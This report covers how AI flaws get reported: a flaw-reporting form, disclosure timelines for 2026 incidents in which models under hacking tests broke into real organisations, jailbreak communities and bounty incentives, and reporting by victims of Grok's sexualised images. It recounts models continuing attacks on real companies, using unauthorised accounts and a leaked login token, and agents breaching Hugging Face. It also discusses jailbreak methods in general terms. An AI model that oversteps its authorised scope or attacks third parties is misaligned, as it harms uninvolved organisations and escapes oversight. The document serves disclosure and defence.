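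The problem with illegal material mostly concerns sexual images of children. Where possessing such an image is a crime, a researcher who attaches one as evidence of a flaw may be breaking the law, and few forms warn about this. FLARE-AI starts with a question about such material. If the person answers yes, it blocks the report and directs them to the appropriate authorities.

The rest of the form depends on two more opening questions: has the flaw already caused harm, and could someone with bad intentions use it? The answers sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. The father caught the mistake before giving the medicine, and an attacker would have little use for it, so he would file a hazard report and wouldn't see the questions about attackers and their methods.

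The form has eight steps. People can answer "unknown" if they can't identify the model, hover over technical terms to see explanations, and read the policies of the company whose product they selected. Separate questions cover how severe the flaw is for one person and for society, to account for problems such as sycophancy.

Once the report is finished, the reporter can download it without sending it to anyone, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy. The reporter can also choose from dozens of recipients, including developers, government agencies, coordinators and public databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected model and the type of flaw, then delivers the report by email or directly into the recipient's system. The report's format labels each piece of information, so a recipient's software can read the report and pass it to the right internal team.

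Longpre and colleagues illustrate this with a sample report about someone extracting part of the inner workings of two OpenAI models. It rates the flaw as highly severe but uncommon, states that the reporter intends to publish within 30 days, and lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as recipients. A triage team would see the affected models, the severity and the publication deadline before reading the technical description.

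The routing may be FLARE-AI's most useful feature, because the finder can notify rival companies at once without relying on them to tell each other. The paper acknowledges that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason for not storing reports. Some security researchers also warned that such a system could fill up with reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt, and suggested software to detect them.

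So far there is little evidence of how well the system works. In the consultations, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems the researchers ran into, such as confusing terms. The paper does not give completion times or compare the quality of these reports with that of reports written on other forms. It leaves the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to the routing, but that doesn't show how quickly they will act on the reports they receive.

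FLARE-AI is also meant for everyday users, but its testers were experts. A parent using it would have to complete at least six fields, which takes much more effort than pressing thumbs-down.

### How long disclosure took in five cases

In the summer of 2026, several developers reported that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, and some published unusually precise dates. In four of the cases, the tests came from Irregular, a company that developers hire to measure their models' hacking skills. In these tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The network should have been cut off from the internet but wasn't, and some models attacked real companies.

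The fifth case came from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. During the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services without AISI's authorisation.

The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an OpenAI post (2026), and press reports on Meta and Google. "Contained" is the date by which the tester or developer had stopped the activity or closed the route to the internet.

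| Case | Developer knew | Contained | Made public | Days from knowing to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | 24 July | 23 July | 30 July | 6 |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | 6 |
| OpenAI, AISI's test | 3 August | 28 July | 4 August | 1 |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Late July | By 7 August | By 7 August | 11 at most |
| Google, Irregular's tests | Late July | By 7 August | 18 September | About 50 |

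Anthropic's containment date is a day before the date it knew of the three incidents because it stopped all its cyber evaluations as soon as it found suspicious records, then confirmed the incidents the next day. The containment date for Meta and Google relies on Irregular's statement that it had no open issues, which Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

These times are probably close to the best any finder could expect. The reports came from hired testers, a government institute and, in Anthropic's case, the company itself. They went straight to people who understood them, and nobody had to argue whether breaking into a real company was in scope. An independent researcher with a less dramatic finding would have none of these advantages.

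Noticing the problem took much longer than dealing with it. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the company found it, and Google's incidents were in May. When Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations its models had broken into, neither had detected the activity. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. AISI's monitoring was much faster, detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after its test began. AISI contained the activity in about an hour, then took another six days to tell OpenAI.

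The table also covers only the part of the problem that was easy to fix. Irregular could close an internet connection in days, but some of the models had also behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on with the attack. Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was not. Anthropic said it would do more training to address how far Mythos 5 had gone, but did not say when it would finish.

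Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It points out that it had told the models they had no internet access, and that its newest model stopped by itself after identifying the target as real. Both points are reasonable, but the company also warns that three isolated incidents do not make a controlled comparison. The behaviour therefore could not yet be counted as fixed when Anthropic published its account, a week after its review began.

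### How one fault came to light at four developers

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a different test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

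Anthropic told Irregular about the faulty setup on 27 July. Neither company had known about it before Anthropic's review. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had been involved in a similar incident. The dates suggest that Anthropic's message led to Irregular's. If so, OpenAI's disclosure helped uncover another problem at OpenAI within eight days.

A private report could not have achieved this, because OpenAI could not have known that Anthropic had something to look for. Publishing an incident prompts other developers to search records that only they can see, which is a reason to publish even after the original problem is fixed and every known victim has been told.

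Informing the other developers was relatively easy because the fault was at a single supplier, Irregular, which knew who its customers were. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue, and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic's account differs in that Anthropic informed Irregular. When several models share a flaw because their developers trained them in similar ways, there is no customer list to show which developers to inform.

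All four developers knew by the end of July, but their public disclosures were spread over seven weeks, from 30 July to 18 September. In each company's case, at least one model was supposed to attack a fictional company and instead broke into a real one with the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported this about Meta's model and said that Meta and Anthropic both blamed a setup error by Irregular.

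Google published last, and only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the story. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had thought the incidents did not require public disclosure. The company said its model had stopped in all three cases. It also said it had notified the authorities and made sure the affected companies knew.

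Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the separate announcements made one supplier's badly configured test look like four developers losing control of their models, and so like a problem with what the models can do. The argument has some merit, but the connection wasn't secret. OpenAI mentioned related incidents at other developers in its post of 4 August, and by 7 August Semafor had linked three of the companies to Irregular. The main missing detail was Google's involvement.

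Fifty days would be well within a normal software embargo, but an embargo protects people while a flaw is still open, and Irregular had closed this one by early August. The delay probably did little harm to other developers, who already had enough information to check their own tests. It left the public with an incomplete count of the affected companies for six weeks.

AISI's test shows another reason for someone to see records from more than one company. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two involving OpenAI's model and the rest another developer's. In one, OpenAI's model used a login token that the other developer's agent had left in public view. A developer with only its own model's records would have seen part of what happened, but AISI had run both models and could connect their actions.

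The companies have promised to share more of what they learn about testing. Irregular is writing a white paper on how to run such tests safely. OpenAI said it would bring together other developers, independent testers and national AI institutes to agree on common practices. OpenAI also plans clearer rules on when testers must notify developers of an incident. These plans cover security tests that developers and governments run themselves.

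## Why do jailbreak communities publish some exploits and withhold others?

Bounties and coordinated disclosure depend on the finder wanting the developer to know. Many people who look for jailbreaks have other aims. They may post a method for anyone to copy, share it with a few friends, sell it or forget about it, and the developer may learn of it late or not at all.

### Who takes part, and where they meet

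Hobbyists look for jailbreaks for fun, and professional testers do it for pay. Some users want an answer the model refuses to give, often for explicit fiction or role-play, and criminals want help with fraud or hacking. One person can belong to several of these groups. Some people may turn to jailbreaks because safeguards block their ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that many users found the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 too broad.

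*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on hobbyists and professionals. The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They began with the people who posted most about jailbreaks and asked each one for more names. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, but only four agreed to talk.

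Finding a jailbreak took little training at the time. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), by Yu and colleagues, includes a study in which 92 people of varied backgrounds tried to write jailbreaks. According to the summary by Inie and colleagues, people without technical training succeeded, though those who rated their own knowledge highly tended to do better.

The interviewees met on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, where one invitation-only group admitted professional testers from any company. One interviewee estimated the active core on Twitter at "maybe at most like a dozen people". The wider community was much larger. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, from 803 accounts. About 79% of the accounts posted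 only one, while 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days. The most persistent shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days.

Criminals are largely missing from both studies. Inie and colleagues studied people who shared their work openly and described themselves as harmless. Shen and colleagues could collect prompts only from places they could find and join. They cite earlier work that found jailbreak prompts in underground services built on public models, but the people who run such services have no reason to talk to researchers.

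### Reasons to publish

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed gave fun as a motive. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many were also curious about what a model would do. Even a failed attempt could be entertaining. One man wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters and got a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged.

People who get a result they enjoy usually want to show it to somebody. About 100,000 people saw one participant's post of ChatGPT rewriting a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. Public posts can also lead to paid work. One interviewee admitted he wanted to be hired as a tester, and a public post makes a better work sample than a confidential report.

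Others published because they were worried. One didn't want the public to believe that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had the technology under control, and hoped to show that safeguards fail against a clever opponent. Another wanted to warn programmers that some products were unsafe to build while a certain attack had no fix. He described a website that wrote illustrated children's stories and, after an attack, showed pictures of beheadings. A private report to the model's developer would not have warned the other programmers building on the same model.

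Publishing also helped other testers. The interviewees adapted each other's prompts and were careful to give credit. Members of professional testing teams built collections of attacks from Twitter posts, and developers consulted the collections that a few prolific users maintained. In early 2023, a public post could reach a developer's testers without anyone filling in a form.

Interviewees faced little social backlash for publicising jailbreaks. Only one had received a complaint, and only once. But the researchers had chosen people who already posted in public, so the interviews help explain why people publish jailbreaks but can't show how many others find them and keep quiet.

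### Reasons to keep quiet

Publishing a jailbreak also shows it to the developer. Shen and colleagues found people on Discord asking others not to spread prompts to public sites, to avoid detection. On average, prompts reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, but one group of similar prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to those websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

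Anyone who wants to keep using a jailbreak therefore has a reason to hide it, whether they use it for horror stories or for fraud. So does anyone who wants to sell one, because buyers won't pay for something that is free online. Some sales are legitimate, such as those to 0DIN, the independent bounty business.

Finders may also withhold an exploit because they worry about the consequences of publishing it. A screenshot posted under a real name is evidence that the person broke the developer's rules, and the developer can close their account. A method that gets a model to answer questions about weapons could hurt people if it spread, and a finder who cares about that may tell nobody rather than work out whom to trust.

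Bounties give people another reason to withhold exploits. Anthropic pays only for "novel" universal jailbreaks, so a finder who hopes for a reward has to keep the method private before reporting it. The non-disclosure agreement keeps it private afterwards.

Many discoveries probably go unreported without anybody deciding to hide them. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should. They relied on memory and scattered notes. Most non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Somebody who improvises for an hour and then closes the window may have nothing to send that a developer could reproduce.

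### How long jailbreaks lasted in 2023

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar prompts, based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into another. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small families over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for each larger family. The prompts known as DAN, short for "do anything now", first appeared in the data on 8 January 2023 and were still circulating in October.

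These figures measure how long people kept sharing versions of a prompt, and the prompt may have stopped working much earlier. They also don't show that wide sharing protects a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts attract more people, who then write variants, while weak ones soon disappear.

To see how long the prompts kept working, the team tried them on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT. The questions covered 13 topics that OpenAI's rules restricted. The table shows the share of questions the model answered.

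| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Widely shared prompts, average | Little-shared prompts, average | Best widely shared prompt | Best little-shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% | 47.7% | 86.7% |

The model answered many of the questions without a jailbreak because the topics included political lobbying and legal opinions as well as malware and fraud. A high success rate is therefore less alarming than it sounds.

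Publication did not lead to a quick fix. The June version resisted the published prompts barely better than the March one. The November version resisted most of them, but it answered far fewer questions with a typical jailbreak attached than without one. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI might have added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Altered versions of the most effective widely shared prompt still worked up to 86% of the time, so the change seems to have blocked familiar wordings without fixing the underlying weakness.

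The team also reported its findings privately to the four developers whose models it names in its disclosure. By the time it submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the Vicuna model, had acknowledged the report. OpenAI may have acted on the report without replying, but a hobbyist who also got no reply would have had little reason to report privately again.

These results are old, and how long a jailbreak lasts may be very different today. Inie and colleagues observed that specific techniques go out of date sooner than the general strategies behind them. One of their interviewees wondered in early 2023 whether prompt injection had already come and gone within a year, but OpenAI was still paying for reports of it in 2026.

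Working methods have also become scarcer in the areas developers guard most heavily. Shen and colleagues tested 55 widely shared prompts on GPT-3.5 in 2023, and 37 of them succeeded more than 80% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues counted about one high-risk vulnerability per 80,000 bounty attempts against Anthropic's later classifiers. The two tests used different questions and counted success differently, so the gap shows only a broad change. A method that few others can find is worth more to a criminal, a buyer or a bounty hunter, so its finder has more reason to hide it.

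### What a finder gains from each choice

Dana, a hypothetical horror writer, finds a method that gets a chatbot to answer most of the requests it normally refuses. She could share it with four friends, post it on a Discord server with 200 members, publish it openly or apply to a bounty program.

Suppose each person who knows the method has about a 1% chance of leaking it each week, independently of the others, and the developer blocks it as soon as it leaks. Dana and her four friends would average 0.05 leaks a week, so the method would last about 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 weeks. The 200 people on the server would average two leaks a week, so it would last about half a week.

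Even the small group has only a 7% chance of keeping the secret for a year. If one of its five members is careless and has a 20% chance of leaking it each week, the expected time before a leak falls from 20 weeks to about four. A group that wants to keep using a method therefore has reason to stay small and choose its members carefully. Real groups may keep secrets better than this example suggests. Many more than five people had probably seen the Discord prompts that took 109 days to reach other sites, so either those people leaked far less often than 1% a week or few of them thought the prompts worth reposting.

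Faster fixes protect the public, but they also make hiding a method relatively more worthwhile. If the developer takes eight weeks to block a public jailbreak, the friends can use the method for 28 weeks and the server for eight and a half, a ratio of about three to one. If the developer blocks it immediately, those times fall to 20 weeks and half a week, a ratio of forty to one.

A developer can counter this by looking for jailbreaks in its own records, since even a secret method leaves traces there when somebody uses it. If monitoring has a 5% chance each week of catching Dana's method, the method's expected life among the five friends halves to 10 weeks. Its expected life on the server barely changes, because it would nearly always leak before monitoring caught it. Monitoring is therefore most useful against methods that nobody is going to publish.

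Now suppose Dana thinks she has a 2% chance of winning a $50,000 bounty. Applying is worth $1,000 to her on average, before subtracting what she gives up by staying silent. She should publish if she values the attention and possible work from a public post at $1,500, and apply if she values them at $200. A professional tester with a 20% chance could expect $10,000, and would have to value publicity at more than that to turn it down.

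The 2% is invented, but Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 offers a rough comparison. By HackerOne's figures, about 1.2% of entrants won something, and the rewards averaged $162 per entrant. Dana already has a working method, which most entrants presumably lacked when they started, but her horror stories are weak evidence of whether it would work on a company's secret biology questions. In the private programmes she would have to sign the non-disclosure agreement before finding out, so she would have to stay silent even if the method failed and she earned nothing.

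| Choice | What the finder gains | What the finder gives up | Whom it tends to attract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish openly | Attention, credit, perhaps a job | The method, once the developer reacts | Hobbyists, job-seekers, believers in openness |
| Share with a large group | Standing, and help with improving the method | Most of the method's life | Hobbyists who enjoy the company |
| Keep it in a small group | Continued use, or something to sell | Public credit | People who want restricted output, and criminals |
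| Apply to a private bounty | A small chance of a large payment | Time, and the freedom to discuss the method | Professionals who rate their chances highly |
| Tell the developer without payment | A chance of a fix, and freedom to publish later | Time | Academics and worried finders |

Raising the bounty to $100,000 would double its value to Dana but do little to attract someone who objects to secrecy on principle. Even a guaranteed $50,000 might not be enough for that person.

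### Pliny the Liberator and Fable 5

An anonymous hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator is probably the best-known publisher of jailbreaks. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), which relays a profile in TIME, he began posting his methods after several companies ignored his private warnings. He says he wants people to understand the risks before someone malicious exploits them. Infobae doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check how they handled his reports, but his account is plausible because Shen and colleagues also got no response.

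Infobae reports that Pliny has helped OpenAI strengthen its safeguards and has received money from the investor Marc Andreessen. But he turned down Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, according to Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter about AI engineering. VentureBeat reported on the first day of the 2025 challenge that an interface bug had let Pliny and others move through the levels without jailbreaking the model. He seems to have tried the public demonstration and then declined to compete on Anthropic's terms.

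Latent Space links Pliny's decisions to a belief in "radical transparency". He and a collaborator called John V work with BT6, a group of 28 hackers that wants to be able to open-source its results. A private bounty with a non-disclosure agreement would prevent that, however much it paid. Openness has also helped Pliny, who built his reputation on jailbreaks and prompt templates that anyone could copy. Infobae reports that his Discord community has more than 20,000 members. His principles and his interests both favour publishing, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each matters.

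Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within two days Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" it. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was the model's system prompt, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported.

Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that a real jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers had remained in place. The company also disputed the source and the danger of the answers, and said a wider review of recent use had found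 no sign of anyone getting truly dangerous material past the classifiers.

Much of this dispute comes from the word "jailbreak". It usually means getting a model to answer after it has refused, but Anthropic meant something narrower, defeating the classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects. Pliny could have done the first without the second. Which model produced the answers is a separate question, and Fable 5's design may have added to the confusion. When its classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a screenshot from a Fable 5 session could show the older model's answer.

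Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Pliny gains followers from a quick success against a model that its maker had advertised as hard to break, and Anthropic had a new product to protect. Anthropic's explanation is more specific, but the public has only the company's account of what it found in its usage records.

Publishing was still an effective way for Pliny to get attention. Anthropic examined his examples and answered in public within days, which few people who submit a report form can expect. It also got a free set of examples to check.

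Public accounts were more confusing. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that somebody had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks "within days", and a commenter credited Pliny. Anthropic said that government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Both statements could be true, since a jailbreak can work without being universal.

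### What the developer sees

A developer that learned about jailbreaks only from public posts would get a distorted picture of them, because the showy ones spread, as with other complaints on social media. The interviewees in the study by Inie and colleagues described games in which they tried to make a model explain how to raise the dead, recommend cannibalism or plan to turn the world into paper clips. Several doubted that the offensive answers that got the most press coverage were the most harmful. The harms they raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on systems that take instructions in ordinary language, none of which is especially striking in a screenshot.

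In 2023, a jailbreak prompt's popularity was also a poor predictor of how well it worked. The widely shared prompts worked slightly better than the little-shared ones on the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, then worse on the November version. Three of the 129 little-shared prompts, two from Discord and one from a prompt-sharing website, still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. No widely shared prompt in the test reached 50%. Three prompts are too few to support a general rule, but they show that blocking the famous jailbreaks could leave stronger, obscure ones working.

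People whose jailbreaks keep working on something valuable have the most to gain from keeping them private, so public posts are likely to under-represent those methods. The developer has to find them through its own monitoring, or give finders more reason to report them than to keep using them. But a method isn't necessarily good because it is secret. Someone who boasts of a private jailbreak may have nothing that works when tested, and many hidden methods probably unlock only explicit stories.

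The attention a finding received did not predict its consequences for Fable 5 either. Statements collected by Willison (2026) show that the US government forced the model offline that same week because of a separate, much duller finding.

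## How can people harmed by an AI system they do not use report it?

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself in a group chat usually doesn't know which image generator was used or what the prompt was, and she may not know who made the picture. Someone who finds a jailbreak, by contrast, knows which chatbot they were using and what they typed. A company under attack from an AI agent has much the same problem as the woman, because it has records of what the attacker did but doesn't know whose model was behind it.

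Developers have few other ways to learn what these people know. The man who made the picture got what he wanted, so he won't press thumbs-down. If the developer's classifiers judged his request harmless, its monitoring will miss the failure too. The woman may be the only person who both knows about the failure and wants to report it.

### What a victim can put in a report

To ask a website to remove a picture, a victim has to say where it is, that it shows her, that she didn't consent, and how to contact her. She can supply all of this, but almost none of the details developers need to fix a flaw, such as which model and version made the picture.

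Reports about pictures tend to go to the website that hosts them, which may have no connection with the company whose model made the pictures. If the website deletes the pictures and tells nobody, the developer never learns that its safeguards failed.

When a report reaches the developer, staff have to find the account that requested the output. This is easiest if the model posted the picture publicly, in reply to the request. If the victim has only a file, staff can compare it with past outputs, if the developer keeps them. Some generators also add a watermark or a metadata label, though a screenshot loses the metadata. An AI agent that attacks a company may leave other traces, such as server names and stolen passwords.

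Once staff have found the account, they can delete the content from the company's own services, ban the user or refer the case to the police. US law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. These steps deal with only one person or one picture, so the developer has to change a safeguard to protect future victims from other users.

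### How a ban can close a case too early

Suppose 500 people learn a phrase that gets an image generator to undress the person in a photograph. Each uses it on a different victim, and one victim in fifty complains. The developer confirms all ten complaints and bans the ten accounts responsible. It records the cases as solved, but the phrase still works for the other 490 people and for any of the ten who open a new account.

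This happens easily because the trust and safety team can ban an account without involving the people who could stop the phrase from working. Those people need to see the prompt, but nobody has a reason to send it to them once the case is marked "user banned".

A ban can also leave a developer unable to see what a dangerous person does next. In June 2025, OpenAI employees flagged a ChatGPT account whose conversations described gun violence. Police later suspected the account's user of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026), about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. They decided that the activity did not meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat, and OpenAI banned the account without alerting the authorities. It contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting, months later. Its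 chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised to the town.

Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. The people in danger couldn't have reported the conversations because they had no way to see them.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

On 29 December 2025, X users got a feature that let them alter real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav. People used it to make images of others undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Because Grok replies publicly on X, victims could sometimes see who had requested an image, which is unusual for this kind of abuse.

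A victim in Britain could complain to several organisations, but each could do only part of what she needed. X could delete the picture and suspend the person who requested it. It told reporters that it does both with illegal content, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). The police could investigate the person. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had received complaints and said on 7 January that it had contacted X and xAI.

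Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can investigate whether a platform has adequate systems, but it does not tell platforms which posts to remove. A woman who complained only to Ofcom might therefore have contributed to an investigation without getting her picture deleted.

X's first public response was to warn users. Cress and McMahon (2026), in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, report that X referred the BBC to a statement from its safety account in early January, which said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences. This warning might have worked if only a few people had been misusing the tool.

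Outside counts show that Grok posted many sexualised images of women. AI Forensics, a research group, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than half the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly (2026). A review by The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

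The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. With help from an AI system, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That suggests a total of about three million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. An estimated 23,000 of these showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

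The estimate for children is less certain than the total because, if it was scaled up in the same way, it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. With a sample that small, the true number could be from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging people's ages. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH also did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or establish who had consented. The three million may therefore include pictures of consenting or imaginary adults, so the figure can't be read as a count of victims.

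xAI restricted the feature in two stages.

| Date | What changed | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Users could alter real photographs | Undress people in photographs |
| 9 January 2026 | Only paying users could use the feature | The same, with a subscription |
| 14 January 2026 | New blocks on putting real people in revealing clothing | Get such images through some versions of Grok |

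The first two restrictions came 11 and 16 days after launch. The first limited access to paying customers, who are easier to trace than anonymous users, but they could still use Grok to undress people in photographs.

The second restriction covered "all Grok users" (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*), but apparently not every way of using Grok. Taylor Wessing says it reportedly applied to Grok's public posts on X but not to the Grok assistant there, and that it worked partly by blocking users by location. The next morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear. Engadget says the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images.

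Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" of prompts for unexpected results and said that the company fixes such bugs immediately. Some users may well have found ways around the safeguards, but that can't plausibly account for 190 images a minute. The simpler explanation is that the feature did what people asked, so victims were reporting a product decision as much as a bug.

Regulators were pressing X while it made these changes. Ofcom contacted the company on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties under examination, which include assessing risks before making a significant change to the service and removing illegal content swiftly once the company knows about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue,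 whichever is greater, and in the most serious continuing cases can ask a court to block a service.

Ofcom (2026) welcomed the changes of 14 January but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. The European Commission had already ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Those documents might show when complaints first reached somebody who could change Grok. The public dates can't show whether xAI was responding to victims, regulators or bad publicity.

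In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Its Grok investigation was still running in October, nine months after it began, and was now focused on illegal content and X's systems for reports and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom may therefore establish how X handled victims' reports, but too late to help anyone who reported an image in January.

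### What the Take It Down Act requires

The US Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, so the duty to remove images was not yet in force during the Grok episode. Since May 2026, a person shown in an intimate image published without their consent, or someone acting for them, can ask a covered platform to remove it. The platform must do so within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies it knows about. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these rules.

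A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the person believes in good faith they did not consent, and contact details. Victims don't have to know how the image was made. The Act covers computer-made fakes as well as real photographs, but a fake has to look authentic to a reasonable person and show nudity or sexual conduct as the law defines them. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini would probably fall outside the Act, even if it humiliates her.

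The Act's removal duty falls mainly on websites and apps that exist for users to post content. X is one of them, and belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of Grok. A company that only supplies an image generator, whose output stays private until a user posts it elsewhere, would usually have no such duty.

Even a developer that runs a platform can comply with the removal rules without changing its model. The rules do not require it to find the prompt that produced the image, look for other victims of the same user, tell its safety team or test whether the model will make the image again. A platform has 48 hours to remove an image, and at the average rate CCDH estimated, Grok would have made about 550,000 more sexualised images in that time. The rule on identical copies doesn't help much when a generator can produce a slightly different version in seconds.

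The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images without consent, which may deter some people from doing so. This part was already in force in January 2026. Quick removal helps the victim a great deal even if the developer learns nothing from it, because each extra day gives more people a chance to see and copy the image.

### How Hugging Face's attacker turned out to be OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and found the intrusion when several alerts together pointed to a break-in. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It closed the route the attackers had used, replaced the stolen passwords and digital keys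 for its systems, told the police and published its account on 16 July.

By then Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. It didn't know whether the attacker had jailbroken a commercial model or used one that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

When Hugging Face, the victim, tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers, and said it was reporting the problem to the providers concerned.

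On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July.) The two companies realised only days later that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

The discovery began on 19 July, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, where agents were attacking the company's own infrastructure. This activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and staff at first saw no connection between the two. They traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit security flaws.

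The next day, staff examined files from an outside storage account where the agents had kept stolen material. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account while investigating.

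The matching credentials alone might have been a coincidence, since the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where other attackers could have found them too. The server name and the storage account made a coincidence very unlikely. Hugging Face's clue and OpenAI's files each pointed to the other company, but the companies made the link only when they compared them. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint to the police.

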